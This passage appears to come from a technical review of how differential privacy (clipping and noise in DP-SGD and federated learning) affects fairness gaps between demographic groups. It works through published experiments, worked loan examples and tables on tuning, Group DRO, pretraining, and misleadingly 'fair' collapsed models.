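Ignoring a logarithmic factor, doubling the number of records halves the maximum change in any gap between groups. Mangold and colleagues prove a bound for DP-SGD that shrinks at the same rate.

### A bound for the bank

Suppose the bank from the earlier example trains a linear model with 10 parameters, and that Λ = 2, μ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 1/n². Suppose L/|ρ| averages 4 for good borrowers in group A and 10 for those in group B, who are closer to the boundary. Group B has 80 of the 480 good borrowers, so the average over all 480 is 5. χ is therefore 9 for group A and 15 for group B. The table gives limits that hold with 99% probability.

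| Training records | Limit on d | Limit on change in equal opportunity gap, group A | Limit on change, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.31 | None (above 100 points) | None (above 100 points) |
| 10,000 | 0.036 | 32 points | 53 points |
| 100,000 | 0.0040 | 3.6 points | 6.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |

A bank with a million records can be confident that privacy noise hardly affects either group, but the theorem does not justify that confidence for a bank with ten thousand.

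Mangold and colleagues trained logistic regression models at ε = 1 and computed an upper bound on how far privacy could move the equal opportunity gap, averaged over men and women. The bound was 10.4 points with 182,339 records about celebrity photographs and 0.17 points with 1.5 million US census records. On both datasets, it became informative at around 100,000 records. They also trained 100 private models at each setting, and the actual gaps stayed much closer to the non-private model's than the bound required, so a loose bound is not evidence of harm.

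But the theorem leaves out much of what worries the other side. Neural networks do not have strongly convex losses. Even if someone extended the result to them, the limit on d grows with √p, so the limit for a network with five million parameters would be about 700 times as loose as the limit for the bank's ten-parameter model. The theorem also covers noise but not clipping. Output perturbation does not use clipping, and the version of DP-SGD in the proof does not need it because Λ already limits the length of every gradient. In practice, developers often set the clipping bound well below the length of many gradients, which causes a bias that need not shrink as the data grow. In Zhao and colleagues' example of estimating a mean, a larger dataset with the same proportions would give the same wrong answer.

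In federated learning, n must be the number of units the privacy guarantee protects. If it protects whole clients, five hospitals with a million patients between them have n = 5, and the bound is useless. The bound would be much more useful for a million phones, where n is one million.

Finally, the bound is relative. The private model cannot be much less fair than the best ordinary one, but the ordinary one may itself be very unfair. The same inequality also limits how much less fair the ordinary model can be than the private one, and Mangold and colleagues suggest using this for audits. A company that cannot share its model could give an auditor a differentially private copy, and the auditor could use the copy's fairness gaps to calculate an upper limit on the original's.

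### Settings chosen for private training

If closeness is what matters, the early experiments may have made private training look worse than it needs to be. Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, point out that earlier researchers mostly took the settings that worked best without privacy and added clipping and noise, so they were comparing a well-tuned ordinary model with a badly tuned private one.

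To test this, they used five tabular datasets to predict income (two datasets), employment, passing the bar exam and re-arrest. They searched over learning rate, batch size, number of layers, clipping bound and several other settings, separately for ordinary and private training, and chose the settings with the highest AUC in each search. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 50% is equivalent to guessing. They divided people by sex and race together and measured each gap between the best-off and worst-off subgroups. The table shows how often the gap was wider than in the tuned ordinary model.

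| Gap | Private model with the ordinary model's settings | Private model with its own settings |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | Wider on 3 of 5 datasets | Wider on 2 of 5 |
| Demographic parity | Wider on 3 of 5 | Wider on 0 of 5 |
| Equalized odds | Wider on 4 of 5 | Wider on 1 of 5 |
| Share of positive predictions that are correct | Wider on 2 of 5 | Wider on 2 of 5 |

On the newer of the two income datasets, the equalized odds gap was 44 points without privacy, 85 points with private training on the old settings, and 38 points with private training after retuning. Overall AUC fell from 88.8% without privacy to 81.6% on the old settings, and recovered to 88.2% after retuning. The retuned model's final training run had ε = 5, compared with ε = 27 for the untuned model.

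These counts show only the direction of each change, and some changes are small compared with the variation between runs. Some subgroups are also tiny. The older income dataset has 60 American Indian women in its test data, few of whom are likely to have high incomes. The retuned model's equalized odds gap on that dataset was exactly 80 points in all ten runs, which suggests that a handful of people determined it.

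*Private and Fair Machine Learning* repeated the test in 2025 with larger groups, significance tests and the same ε of 5 for tuned and untuned models. It used four tabular datasets, the celebrity photographs and the digits with few 8s. Retuning improved overall accuracy on all six but closed gaps much less reliably. With the old settings, privacy had widened the accuracy gap on four datasets. Retuning removed the extra gap on the re-arrest data and reduced it on the income data, but made no significant difference on the photographs or the digits.

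The two studies' results differ most on employment. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues found that retuning narrowed every gap, whereas the 2025 study found no improvement in any of them. Both used the same survey, but one compared subgroups by sex and race and the other compared people with and without difficulty seeing. A setting that helps one minority may therefore do little for another in the same data.

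Choosing settings for fairness as well as accuracy would probably not help much, because in the 2025 experiments, private models with similarly high accuracy also had similar accuracy gaps. Poor tuning therefore explains part of the harm in the early studies, and on some datasets all of it, but it can't explain the results for the photographs and digits.

Tuning also uses privacy budget, because every trial run learns from the private data. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues put the total for their procedure at ε = 27: 20 for cross-validation, 2 for the randomised search and 5 for the final model. That is far above the 10 that Ponomareva and colleagues treat as the upper end of reasonable protection. The total is a cautious upper limit, and *Private and Fair Machine Learning* cites experiments in which tuning leaked very little in realistic conditions. But that paper's own ε of 5 covers a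 single training run and excludes the search. In a federated setting, tuning would also require more communication, since each trial needs its own rounds with the clients.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which a small group contributes little. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

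minimise over θ: the largest L_a(θ) among all groups a

where L_a(θ) is again the average loss of group a. The developer has to know each person's group during training but not afterwards.

Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, trained models with both objectives on five datasets. Four of them appear in the table, which compares models without privacy to models at ε of about 1. The gap is the difference in score between the best-off and worst-off groups. The groups combine gender with hair colour for the photographs, and gender with age for the texts. The score is accuracy for the photographs and F1 for the texts. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found.)

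| Task | Gap with the ordinary objective | Gap with Group DRO | Overall score with Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | 55.6 → 77.0 | 51.4 → 5.6 | 95.3 → 87.3 |
| Topic of blog posts | 10.8 → 13.6 | 7.8 → 7.7 | 69.2 → 63.0 |
| Sentiment of UK product reviews | 1.8 → 3.7 | 3.0 → 2.5 | 93.1 → 82.0 |
| Sentiment of US product reviews | 5.5 → 10.9 | 3.6 → 2.1 | 89.9 → 34.2 |

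On the fifth dataset, models used a recording of a company's earnings call to predict how much its share price would vary. Only 12% of the speakers were women. Differential privacy nearly doubled the gap in prediction error between men and women under both objectives.

Privacy widened the gap on all five datasets with the ordinary objective. Hansen and colleagues report that it narrowed the gap on four of the five with Group DRO, but only the result for photographs is convincing. The other three gaps narrowed by 1.5 points or less, which is within the variation between runs. The narrow gap on the US reviews means very little, since the model had become poor for everyone.

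In the photographs, the gap almost vanished even though blond men were fewer than 1% of the training examples. Overall accuracy was lower, however, at 87.3% for the private model with Group DRO compared with 93.2% for the private model with the ordinary objective. Hansen and colleagues think that the privacy noise acts as regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Earlier researchers had found that Group DRO works well in large networks only with strong regularisation or early stopping, and this study used little of either. If that explanation is right, ordinary regularisation might have narrowed the gap just as much without privacy. The result would then show that privacy and Group DRO are compatible, but not that privacy makes models fairer.

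The conference version, *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (2024), has the same results table, so it does not independently confirm the findings. Few others seem to have tried this, at least in medicine. A review, *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), found that studies of differentially private medical models almost never used fairness techniques, such as giving some subgroups more weight.

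### Starting from a pretrained model

A model that has already learned to recognise shapes or sentences needs to learn less from private data, so the noise added for privacy does less damage. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) pretrained a large network on four billion public images and fine-tuned it on ImageNet with DP-SGD. It reached 88.5% accuracy at ε = 8, only 1.4 points below the same network fine-tuned without privacy. The 2022 private classifier trained from scratch had reached 32.4% at the same ε.

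They then pretrained a smaller network on 14 million everyday photographs and fine-tuned it to detect disease in two large collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert, the AUC was 90.0% without privacy, 89.2% at ε = 8 and 86.3% at ε = 1. On MIMIC-CXR, the corresponding figures were 81.1%, 79.5% and 76.4%.

For MIMIC-CXR, Berrada and colleagues grouped patients by combinations of age, sex and race and measured how far each subgroup's AUC fell below the overall AUC. Over 20 training runs, the shortfalls at ε = 8 were no larger on average than without privacy, for both small and large subgroups. The differences varied more for the small subgroups. Results were similar on CheXpert and at smaller values of ε. This is probably the best evidence that the harm is avoidable, because the task is realistic and the researchers did not create the minority groups by deleting data.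 They warn that a subgroup may still need some minimum size, and recommend that developers check their own applications.

However, AUC can hide some kinds of harm. It measures how well the model ranks patients within a group, but a hospital also has to choose a threshold above which it treats a score as a sign of disease. If privacy lowers all the scores in one group without changing their order, AUC stays the same but the model misses more of the group's sick patients. AUC and measures that depend on a threshold, such as accuracy, can therefore give different results. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, privacy widened the accuracy gap but not the AUC gap for income, and did the opposite for employment.

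Pretraining doesn't always protect small groups either. Hansen and colleagues used pretrained networks for the photographs, blog posts and reviews, but with the ordinary objective the gaps still widened on all four datasets. At ε of about 10, the gap for the photographs had already risen from 55.6 to 74.6 points.

Another X-ray study falls in between. In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) pretrained a network on public X-rays and fine-tuned it on 153,502 X-rays from a German hospital. AUC was 89.7% without privacy, 87.4% at ε = 7.89 and 83.1% at ε = 0.29. They concluded that privacy largely did not amplify discrimination by age or sex, but the AUC gap between patients under 30 and those 80 or over grew from 3.5 points without privacy to 4.2 at ε = 7.89 and 5.2 at ε = 0.29. Patients under 30 were the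 smallest age group but lost the least AUC, probably because their X-rays are easier to read. Across the eight diagnoses, the loss of AUC had almost no correlation with the number of examples (r = 0.06), but diagnoses that were already difficult tended to lose more. This fits the evidence from the census data that difficulty can matter more than size.

The same study also trained a model without pretraining on a much smaller set of 1,625 abdominal scans. At ε = 8, AUC was nearly as high as without privacy. At ε of about 1 or below, the model began to do noticeably worse for some age groups. Preventing strong privacy from widening the gaps may require both large datasets and pretraining.

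Pretraining also matters. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, fine-tuned one type of network from five sets of initial weights on five collections of chest X-rays. The table gives averages over the five collections, and arrows show the change from no privacy to ε ≤ 1. The age gap is the difference in AUC between the best and worst of three age bands, and the last column gives the lowest AUC among the two sexes and the three age bands.

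| Starting point | Overall AUC (%) | Age gap (points) | AUC of worst subgroup at ε ≤ 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on labelled chest X-rays | 87.1 → 82.1 | 3.9 → 4.4 | 78.2 |
| The same, with private pretraining | 84.4 → 77.2 | 6.1 → 7.2 | 69.7 |
| Pretrained on everyday images without labels | 85.7 → 73.2 | 5.0 → 6.2 | 66.3 |
| Pretrained on everyday images with labels | 84.6 → 66.8 | 6.6 → 6.2 | 61.3 |
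| Random values | 63.9 → 52.1 | 4.8 → 3.6 | 49.8 |

The model that started from random values has the narrowest age gap under privacy, but only because its predictions are no better than chance for every age group. Judged by the worst subgroup, it is the least fair of the five models, and the model pretrained on X-rays is the best by a wide margin, though even its age gap grew slightly under privacy. The study did not cover race, which the curated data do not record.

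Pretraining on everyday images helped much less here than it had for Berrada and colleagues. On CheXpert, the model pretrained with labels lost about 15 points of AUC at ε ≤ 1, while Berrada and colleagues' model lost fewer than four at ε = 1. The two teams used different networks and sets of diagnoses, and Berrada and colleagues also had a much larger pretraining collection and very large batches. A single hospital can rarely match this, and neither can a few hospitals under client-level privacy, where a large batch corresponds to a round with many clients.

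Starting from a better pretrained model may raise accuracy for everyone without changing the gaps between groups. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) compared ways of adapting pretrained models without privacy protection, using a test set balanced by demographic group. The method with the best overall performance did not consistently have smaller gaps by race, sex or type of X-ray.

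The best starting point in the 2026 comparison raises its own privacy problem, because an ordinary guarantee for fine-tuning doesn't protect the patients whose X-rays were used for pretraining. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues made the pretraining private as well, at ε = 7.93, the AUC of the worst subgroup fell from 78.2% to 69.7%. That was still higher than with either kind of pretraining on everyday images, but the age gap, at 7.2 points, was the widest of the five.

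## Whether equal opportunity and demographic parity gaps widen together in federated training

Most of the evidence so far compares groups by accuracy or AUC. A bank may care more about how groups differ in refusals of good borrowers (the equal opportunity gap) or in approvals overall (the demographic parity gap). Private training does not always move these two gaps in the same direction, so a study that reports only one can miss a change in the other. In federated experiments on census data, clipping and noise widened the equal opportunity gap, but the noisiest models had the narrowest demographic parity gaps.

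### What the parity gap is made of

The share of a group that receives a positive prediction depends on its base rate b, which is the share of members whose true outcome is positive:

positive rate = b · TPR + (1 − b) · FPR

Suppose half of group A and a fifth of group B would repay a loan. An ordinary model approves 80% of the people in A who would repay and 70% of those in B, which are the groups' true positive rates (TPR). It also approves 10% of the people in each group who would not repay, which is the false positive rate (FPR). It therefore approves 45% of A and 22% of B overall, so the equal opportunity gap is 10 percentage points and the demographic parity gap is 23.

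Now suppose private training reduces the true positive rates to 60% for A and 40% for B, and the false positive rate to 5% in both groups. The model then approves 32.5% of A and 12% of B. The equal opportunity gap doubles to 20 points, but the parity gap falls to 20.5 points.

Some algebra shows why. The difference between the two positive rates equals

b_B · (TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − b_B) · (FPR_A − FPR_B) + (b_A − b_B) · (TPR_A − FPR_A)

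The first term is the equal opportunity gap multiplied by B's base rate, and the second comes from the difference in false positive rates. The third depends on how different the base rates are and on how well the model tells good borrowers from bad ones in group A. In the example, the first term grows from 2 points to 4, while the third shrinks from 21 to 16.5. (In the earlier table of a thousand loan applications, each term contributes 6 of the 18 points.)

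Clipping and noise usually make a model worse at telling good borrowers from bad, which shrinks the third term. If few people in B would repay, the first term is too small to offset this, even when B's good borrowers fare much worse. The table shows how other changes to the same ordinary model would affect the gaps.

| Change to the ordinary model | Equal opportunity gap | Parity gap | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B |
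|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 23 points | 85% | 86% |
| TPR falls by 10 points in B only | 20 | 25 | 85% | 84% |
| TPR falls by 10 points in both groups | 10 | 20 | 80% | 84% |
| FPR falls from 10% to 5% in B only | 10 | 27 | 85% | 90% |
| The private model in the example | 20 | 20.5 | 77.5% | 84% |

The equal opportunity and demographic parity gaps both widen in the second row, where only group B loses true positives. They also tend to move together when the groups have similar base rates, unless a change in false positive rates offsets the effect of the change in true positive rates.

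The last row also shows how accuracy can mislead. Group A loses 7.5 points of accuracy and group B loses only 2, although B's good borrowers lose more of their approvals. B's accuracy falls less because few people in B would repay, so refusing almost all of them is usually correct. Xu, Du and Wu found that private training on the Adult census data reduced accuracy more for men than for women, but this does not rule out a larger loss for women with high incomes.

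### Clipping and noise on census data

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues used the same Adult data to predict who has a high income. In these data, 30% of the men and 10% of the women do. They divided 32,561 training records among about 16,280 simulated users, an average of two each. In each of 1,000 rounds, randomly selected users each computed one gradient from all their records. In the private runs, differential privacy covered each user's whole contribution, with ε = 2 and δ = 5 × 10⁻⁵.

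The experiments used a small network with one hidden layer of 10 units and a deeper one with three hidden layers. None of the runs in the table had a fairness constraint. Each gap is the largest difference between a group and the whole test set.

| Network | Training | Users per round | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Plain | 200 | 85.1% | 12.1 points | 12.2 points |
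| Small | Clipping only | 200 | 84.4% | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Small | Clipping and noise | 200 | 82.8% | 17.1 | 9.3 |
| Small | Clipping and noise | 1,000 | 84.7% | 14.8 | 12.6 |
| Deeper | Plain | 200 | 85.3% | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Deeper | Clipping only | 200 | 84.8% | 16.0 | 13.1 |
| Deeper | Clipping and noise | 200 | 80.4% | 17.4 | 7.3 |
| Deeper | Clipping and noise | 1,000 | 84.7% | 16.7 | 13.2 |

For the small network, the paper's main comparison is between plain and clipped runs with 200 users per round and a private run with 1,000. In that comparison, privacy widened the equal opportunity gap by 2.7 points and the parity gap by 0.4, and noise seems to have reversed some of the harm from clipping. But larger rounds dilute the noise, so the comparison changes both privacy and round size. With 200 users per round in every run, the equal opportunity gap grew from 12.1 to 17.1 points while the parity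 gap fell from 12.2 to 9.3. The same pattern is stronger in the deeper network.

Clipping caused most of the widening in the equal opportunity gap. It added 4.8 points in the small network and 8.2 in the deeper one, which is consistent with the earlier explanation that clipping removes more from the gradients of groups the model fits badly. Adding noise in rounds of the same size widened the gap by another 0.2 points in the small network and 1.4 in the deeper one.

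Clipping alone, by contrast, raised the parity gap by less than a point in each network. Only 10% of the women have high incomes, so a 10-point fall in their true positive rate would lower the share of all women predicted to have a high income by just one point. Adding noise then lowered the parity gap by 3.6 points in the small network and 5.8 in the deeper one.

The fall in the parity gap was probably not an improvement. A perfect model would have a gap of about 13 points on these data, because a third of the people are women and men are three times as likely as women to have high incomes. The plain models were close to that figure, and the noisy models moved away from it as they became less accurate. A model that predicted a low income for everybody would be right about 76% of the time. The plain deeper network beat that by nine points and the noisy one by only four.

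The evidence for the small network is weaker than it looks in the table. Each equal opportunity gap has a margin of error of roughly four points, because the test set contains only about 540 women with high incomes. The small network's gap was 12.1 points in plain federated training but 7.1 when it was trained centrally on batches of 400 records. Two hundred users hold about 400 records between them, so the two procedures are nearly the same calculation. The five-point difference suggests that chance, or the rule for choosing the final model, can change the gap about as much as clipping did. The evidence for the deeper network is stronger, because its gap was similar in central training (7.0 points) and plain federated training (7.8 points), and clipping then doubled it.

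### More users, less noise

Noise did far more damage in a second experiment by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, which used handwritten digits from 3,383 people. They left the images from 45% of the writers black and turned those from another 45% blue. They made the images from the remaining 10% look like white chalk on a blackboard, blurred them and rotated them by 90 degrees. The chalk group was therefore small and hard to classify.

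None of the ten digits in this task is a more desirable answer than the others, so they measured only the accuracy gap. The private runs again used ε = 2.

| Training | Population used to set the noise | Users per round | Accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 100 | 96.0% | 13.4 points |
| Clipping only | None | 100 | 94.6% | 16.6 |
| Clipping and noise | 3,383 | 100 | 80.7% | 40.9 |
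| Clipping and noise | 338,300 | 2,000 | 95.1% | 15.7 |
| Clipping and noise | 3,383,000 | 2,000 | 95.1% | 15.3 |

Accuracy on the chalk digits fell from 83% in plain training to about 40% with noise set for the real population. The network for this task also has many more parameters than the census-data networks, and each parameter receives noise.

The last two rows are hypothetical. The researchers still trained on the same 3,383 people's handwriting, but calculated the noise they would need if the population were 100 or 1,000 times larger. In a larger population, each person is less likely to take part in a given round. That probability fell from 3% to 0.6% and then 0.06%. Each round therefore used less of the privacy budget, so a smaller noise multiplier gave the same ε, even though the researchers set a stricter δ for the larger populations.

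They also increased the number of users per round from 100 to 2,000, which by itself divides the noise in the average by 20 for any given multiplier. No run changed the population or the round size alone, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Increasing the population further, from 338,300 to 3.4 million, made almost no difference, which suggests that the noise was already too small to matter.

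A gap of about 15 points remained, two points above plain training and close to the result for clipping alone. This is consistent with more users diluting the noise but leaving the bias from clipping in place. The evidence for that explanation is weak, because there was no plain or clipping-only run with 2,000 users per round.

For a phone company with millions of users, the choice of clipping bound may therefore affect fairness more than the noise does. A small network of clinics that applies differential privacy at the client level could see results much closer to those in the third row.

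### Why a failed model can look fair

A model that gives everybody the same answer has no equal opportunity or demographic parity gap, but its accuracy gap equals the difference in base rates. In the example with base rates of 50% for A and 20% for B, refusing everyone is right for 50% of A and 80% of B, so the model seems 30 points better for B even though it is useless to both groups.

Partial failure also narrows the gaps. Suppose noise causes the example's ordinary model to reject a random half of the people it would have approved. Every true and false positive rate halves, so the equal opportunity gap falls from 10 points to 5 and the parity gap from 23 to 11.5. The model approves 35% of B's good borrowers instead of 70%, and 40% of A's instead of 80%. If a study reported only the two gaps, this would look like a large gain in fairness.

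Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues saw failures of this kind when they combined a fairness constraint with too much noise. One model had an accuracy gap of 1.5 points on the handwritten digits but recognised only 9.3% of them, no better than guessing among ten. On the census data, another had a parity gap of 1.4 points and an accuracy of 28.1%, so it must have predicted high incomes for most people. A third failure is harder to spot. The model had an equal opportunity gap of 0.2 points, a parity gap of 4.4 points and an accuracy of 80.3%, but always predicting a low income would have given 76%. The share of its positive predictions that were correct also differed by 20.9 points between one group and the whole test set.

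A failed model can also be a misleading baseline. In *Toward the Tradeoffs between Privacy, Fairness and Utility in Federated Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models with fairness constraints on the Adult data, with five clients, and compared Black and white people. Without noise, the errors in both equalized odds and demographic parity fell to zero. With noise, neither error stabilized, and they concluded that privacy destroys fairness while sometimes raising accuracy.

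The accuracy figures suggest another explanation, which is that some of the models trained without noise had collapsed into giving everybody the same answer. Without noise, one client's model was right for 32.20% of Black people and 12.26% of white people, far below what guessing would achieve. With noise, another client's model was right for 67.79% and 87.73%. The two figures for each group add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if one model gave everybody one answer and the other gave everybody the opposite answer. Collapsed models would automatically have fairness errors of zero, and the noise may just have helped training escape the collapse. The results are therefore poor evidence that privacy widens either gap.

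Client fairness has the same weakness. Wasif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, measured how much loss and accuracy varied across 50 clients on four datasets. One dataset contains 284,807 card transactions, of which 0.172% are fraudulent. A model that never flagged fraud would be more than 99.8% accurate overall on this dataset and would have nearly the same accuracy at any client where fraud was this rare. In the study, loss and accuracy varied less across clients as ε increased, but this improvement was slower when the clients' data differed.

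To rule out collapse, a study needs to report each group's true and false positive rates, or at least compare the model's overall accuracy with the accuracy of always predicting the most common label.

### Federated studies since 2025

Researchers seldom measure several fairness gaps across a range of privacy budgets. In medicine, *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* found that few studies examined fairness under privacy, and most of those tested a single privacy level. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) has a more informative design, measuring accuracy, equal opportunity and parity gaps at twelve values of ε from 0.05 to 20, but it trains models on private synthetic data rather than through federated learning. Recent federated papers tend to report only the equal opportunity gap or only the parity gap, or to add the noise somewhere other than the clients' updates.

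El Bacha, Akram and colleagues come closest to testing equal opportunity directly in *Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*. They trained logistic regression models on film ratings from 75 users and on criminal records split among 20 simulated clients. Each client gave more weight to examples from under-represented combinations of sex and outcome, and added its share of the privacy noise to its model. They reported the gap in true positive rates between women and men, and the average of that gap and the corresponding gap in false positive rates. The last column of the table is calculated from these two figures.

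| Data | ε | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings | No privacy | 62.0% | 0.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Film ratings | 10 | 61.2% | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Film ratings | 5 | 59.8% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Film ratings | 1 | 58.8% | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| Criminal records | No privacy | 70.4% | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Criminal records | 10 | 69.4% | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Criminal records | 5 | 68.8% | 2.9 | 0.7 |
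| Criminal records | 1 | 68.0% | 7.0 | 1.6 |

Accuracy falls steadily as privacy gets stronger, but the gaps do not follow a steady trend. At ε = 1, noise mainly widened the gap in false positive rates for the film ratings and the gap in true positive rates for the criminal records. If women and men had given high ratings equally often, the parity gap in the film ratings would have grown from about 1 point to about 3.5. A study that reported only equal opportunity would miss this and find that strong privacy had no effect on fairness in those ratings. The reverse happened in the noisy census runs.

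These differences may not mean much, because the film data include only about 24 women. About 58% of all ratings are also high, and the model at ε = 1 was hardly more accurate than one that called every rating high. The privacy guarantee is unclear too, because the algorithm adds noise set by ε in each of 300 rounds, and simply summing over the rounds would give a total of 300ε. El Bacha and colleagues did not add noise to standard federated averaging, so the table shows the effect of privacy only on a method that already corrected for group imbalance.

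Published results rarely contain enough information to calculate an unreported parity gap. The calculation requires the groups' base rates and the sign of each gap, and many papers give only absolute values. Conventions can vary even within one paper. The survey *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (2026) defines the parity gap as an absolute value but keeps the sign of the equal opportunity gap.

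Other studies concentrate on parity or on a single disparity score. Xue and Yu limit only demographic parity, though they expect that small changes would adapt their algorithm to equal opportunity. *PUFFLE* (2024) compares two models for predicting income. An ordinary model had a parity gap of 23.6 points, while one trained at ε = 1 with a limit on the gap had a gap of 5.5. Accuracy barely changed, from 78.2% to 77.6%. Because the second model adds both privacy and the fairness limit, the comparison does not show the effect of privacy alone.

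*The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) adds noise to the statistics used to correct a model's predictions after training. The disparity over all the data was 1.5 points without privacy, 1.7 at ε = 1, 3.8 at ε = 0.5 and 7.2 at ε = 0.05. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 82%, so a general failure of the model cannot explain the increase. The correction became less precise, but even at ε = 0.05 the disparity was much smaller than the 21.5 points under ordinary federated averaging. These results are little evidence of what happens when clients clip their updates and add noise to them.

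*FedPF* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has each client randomly change some people's recorded group before training. The privacy budget, ε, protects only that attribute. With two groups, a record keeps its true label with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1. The experiments on the Adult data give one discrimination score for each method instead of separate equal opportunity and demographic parity gaps. At the strictest budget, ε = 0.01, the score was 0.71 for *FedPF* and 0.85 for ordinary federated averaging, but both varied by about 0.2, so the difference could be due to chance.

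Their formula for the effect of these random labels is more useful. Each recorded group becomes a mixture of the two true groups, so the groups look more alike than they are. At ε = 1, with two groups of equal size, a real gap of 15 points would appear as about 7 points.

When groups differ in size, randomised labels understate both gaps further, but by different amounts. In the Adult data, women are about a third of all people but only a seventh of those with high incomes. If a client randomised sex at ε = 1, a true parity gap of 15 points between men and women would appear as about 6. An equal opportunity gap of the same size would appear as about 4, because most of the high earners recorded as women would be men. An organisation that monitors fairness with such labels would therefore be more likely to miss the equal opportunity gap than the parity gap, even if the two were equally large.

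## Whether uneven data across clients makes the privacy penalty worse

Clients rarely hold similar data, and several recent papers argue that these differences make clipping and noise more harmful. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) write in *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* that uneven data already make updates unstable and biased, and that a fixed clipping bound and Gaussian noise may make this worse. Other researchers make similar claims about gaps between clients or demographic groups. The few experiments that can test these claims give mixed results for accuracy and little support for the claim about demographic gaps.

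Uneven data usually make a model worse even without privacy, so a wide gap between groups in a private model trained on uneven data proves little by itself. A proper test compares the privacy penalty on even data with the penalty on uneven data, which requires training an ordinary and a private model on each. Suppose uneven data widen the ordinary model's gap from 10 points to 20 and the private model's from 15 to 25. The private model trained on uneven data has the widest gap of the four, but the privacy penalty is five points in both cases, so uneven data have not increased it.

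### Long updates and conflicting updates

A client with unusual data starts each round from a model that fits other clients better. The client has more error to correct, so it tends to send a longer update, which clipping shortens more. In the earlier example of a hundred gradients, this is why clipping reduced the minority's influence only when the minority's data were unevenly spread across clients.

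Noise can do more damage when clients' updates point in different directions. Suppose ten clients each send an update of length 1. The sum of the updates has length 10 if they all point the same way, but only √10, or about 3.2, if they are at right angles to one another. The noise is the same size in both cases, so it is about three times as large relative to the sum when the updates are at right angles.

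Du, Xiang and Wu (2025), in *Mitigating Unfairness in Differentially-Private Federated Learning*, derived how one private step changes the difference between the clients' average loss and the loss of a single client j. Their formula uses the same kind of expansion as the one for a group's extra loss. Subtracting an ordinary step from a private one, and dropping a small term for clipping's effect on curvature, leaves

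change in client j's gap ≈ (g_avg − g_j) · b + ½ η²σ² [tr(H_avg) − tr(H_j)]

Here g_j and H_j are the gradient and Hessian of client j's loss, g_avg and H_avg are their averages over all clients, and b is again the clipping bias. If every client has the same data distribution, both differences are zero, so clipping and noise cannot cause this kind of unfairness between clients.

However, either term can be positive or negative. Noise raises a client's loss by less than average if its loss function has lower curvature than average. If the model already performed poorly for that client, the noise makes performance more equal across clients. The formula also concerns fairness between clients, so it does not rule out unequal losses across demographic groups.

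### Detecting people with different skin tones

Wasif, Moore and Cho (2025), in *RESFL*, trained all four models that the test requires. They used 32,000 photographs from FACET, a dataset for measuring bias in computer vision, in which annotators graded people's apparent skin tone on a ten-level scale. The models had to find the people in each photograph. The accuracy measure, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses people, reports people who are not there or puts them in the wrong place. In the private runs, each client clipped each photograph's gradient and added its own noise, for an example-level guarantee of ε = 1.

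With the photographs split evenly among four clients, differential privacy lowered precision from 0.638 to 0.461. Fairness worsened on both measures, as the disparate impact ratio's distance from 1 rose from 0.216 to 0.395 and the equal opportunity gap widened from 0.236 to 0.288. In the noisiest census models, by contrast, the demographic parity gap had narrowed.

For the uneven split, Wasif and colleagues gave every client the same number of photographs but drew each client's mix of skin tones at random. A given skin tone typically made up 2% to 26% of a client's photographs. They report these results as a combined gap, the average of the two fairness measures. The last column shows how much privacy added to this gap.

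| Clients | Split | Precision, ordinary → private | Share of precision lost | Combined gap, ordinary → private | Extra gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Even | 0.638 → 0.461 | 28% | 0.226 → 0.341 | 0.115 |
| 4 | Uneven | 0.484 → 0.326 | 33% | 0.389 → 0.487 | 0.098 |
| 8 | Even | 0.622 → 0.442 | 29% | 0.240 → 0.394 | 0.154 |
| 8 | Uneven | 0.362 → 0.177 | 51% | 0.428 → 0.452 | 0.024 |

Uneven data made every model less accurate and less fair, and the private model on uneven data had the widest gap with both four and eight clients. But privacy added less to the gap when the data was uneven. This difference is far too large to be chance with eight clients, but it could be chance with four, since each model was run only three times.

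Privacy reduced precision by about the same amount on uneven data as on even data (0.158 against 0.177 with four clients, and 0.184 against 0.180 with eight). As a share of the ordinary model's precision, however, the loss was larger on uneven data, especially with eight clients. This larger relative loss is the experiment's best support for the claim that uneven data increase the privacy penalty.

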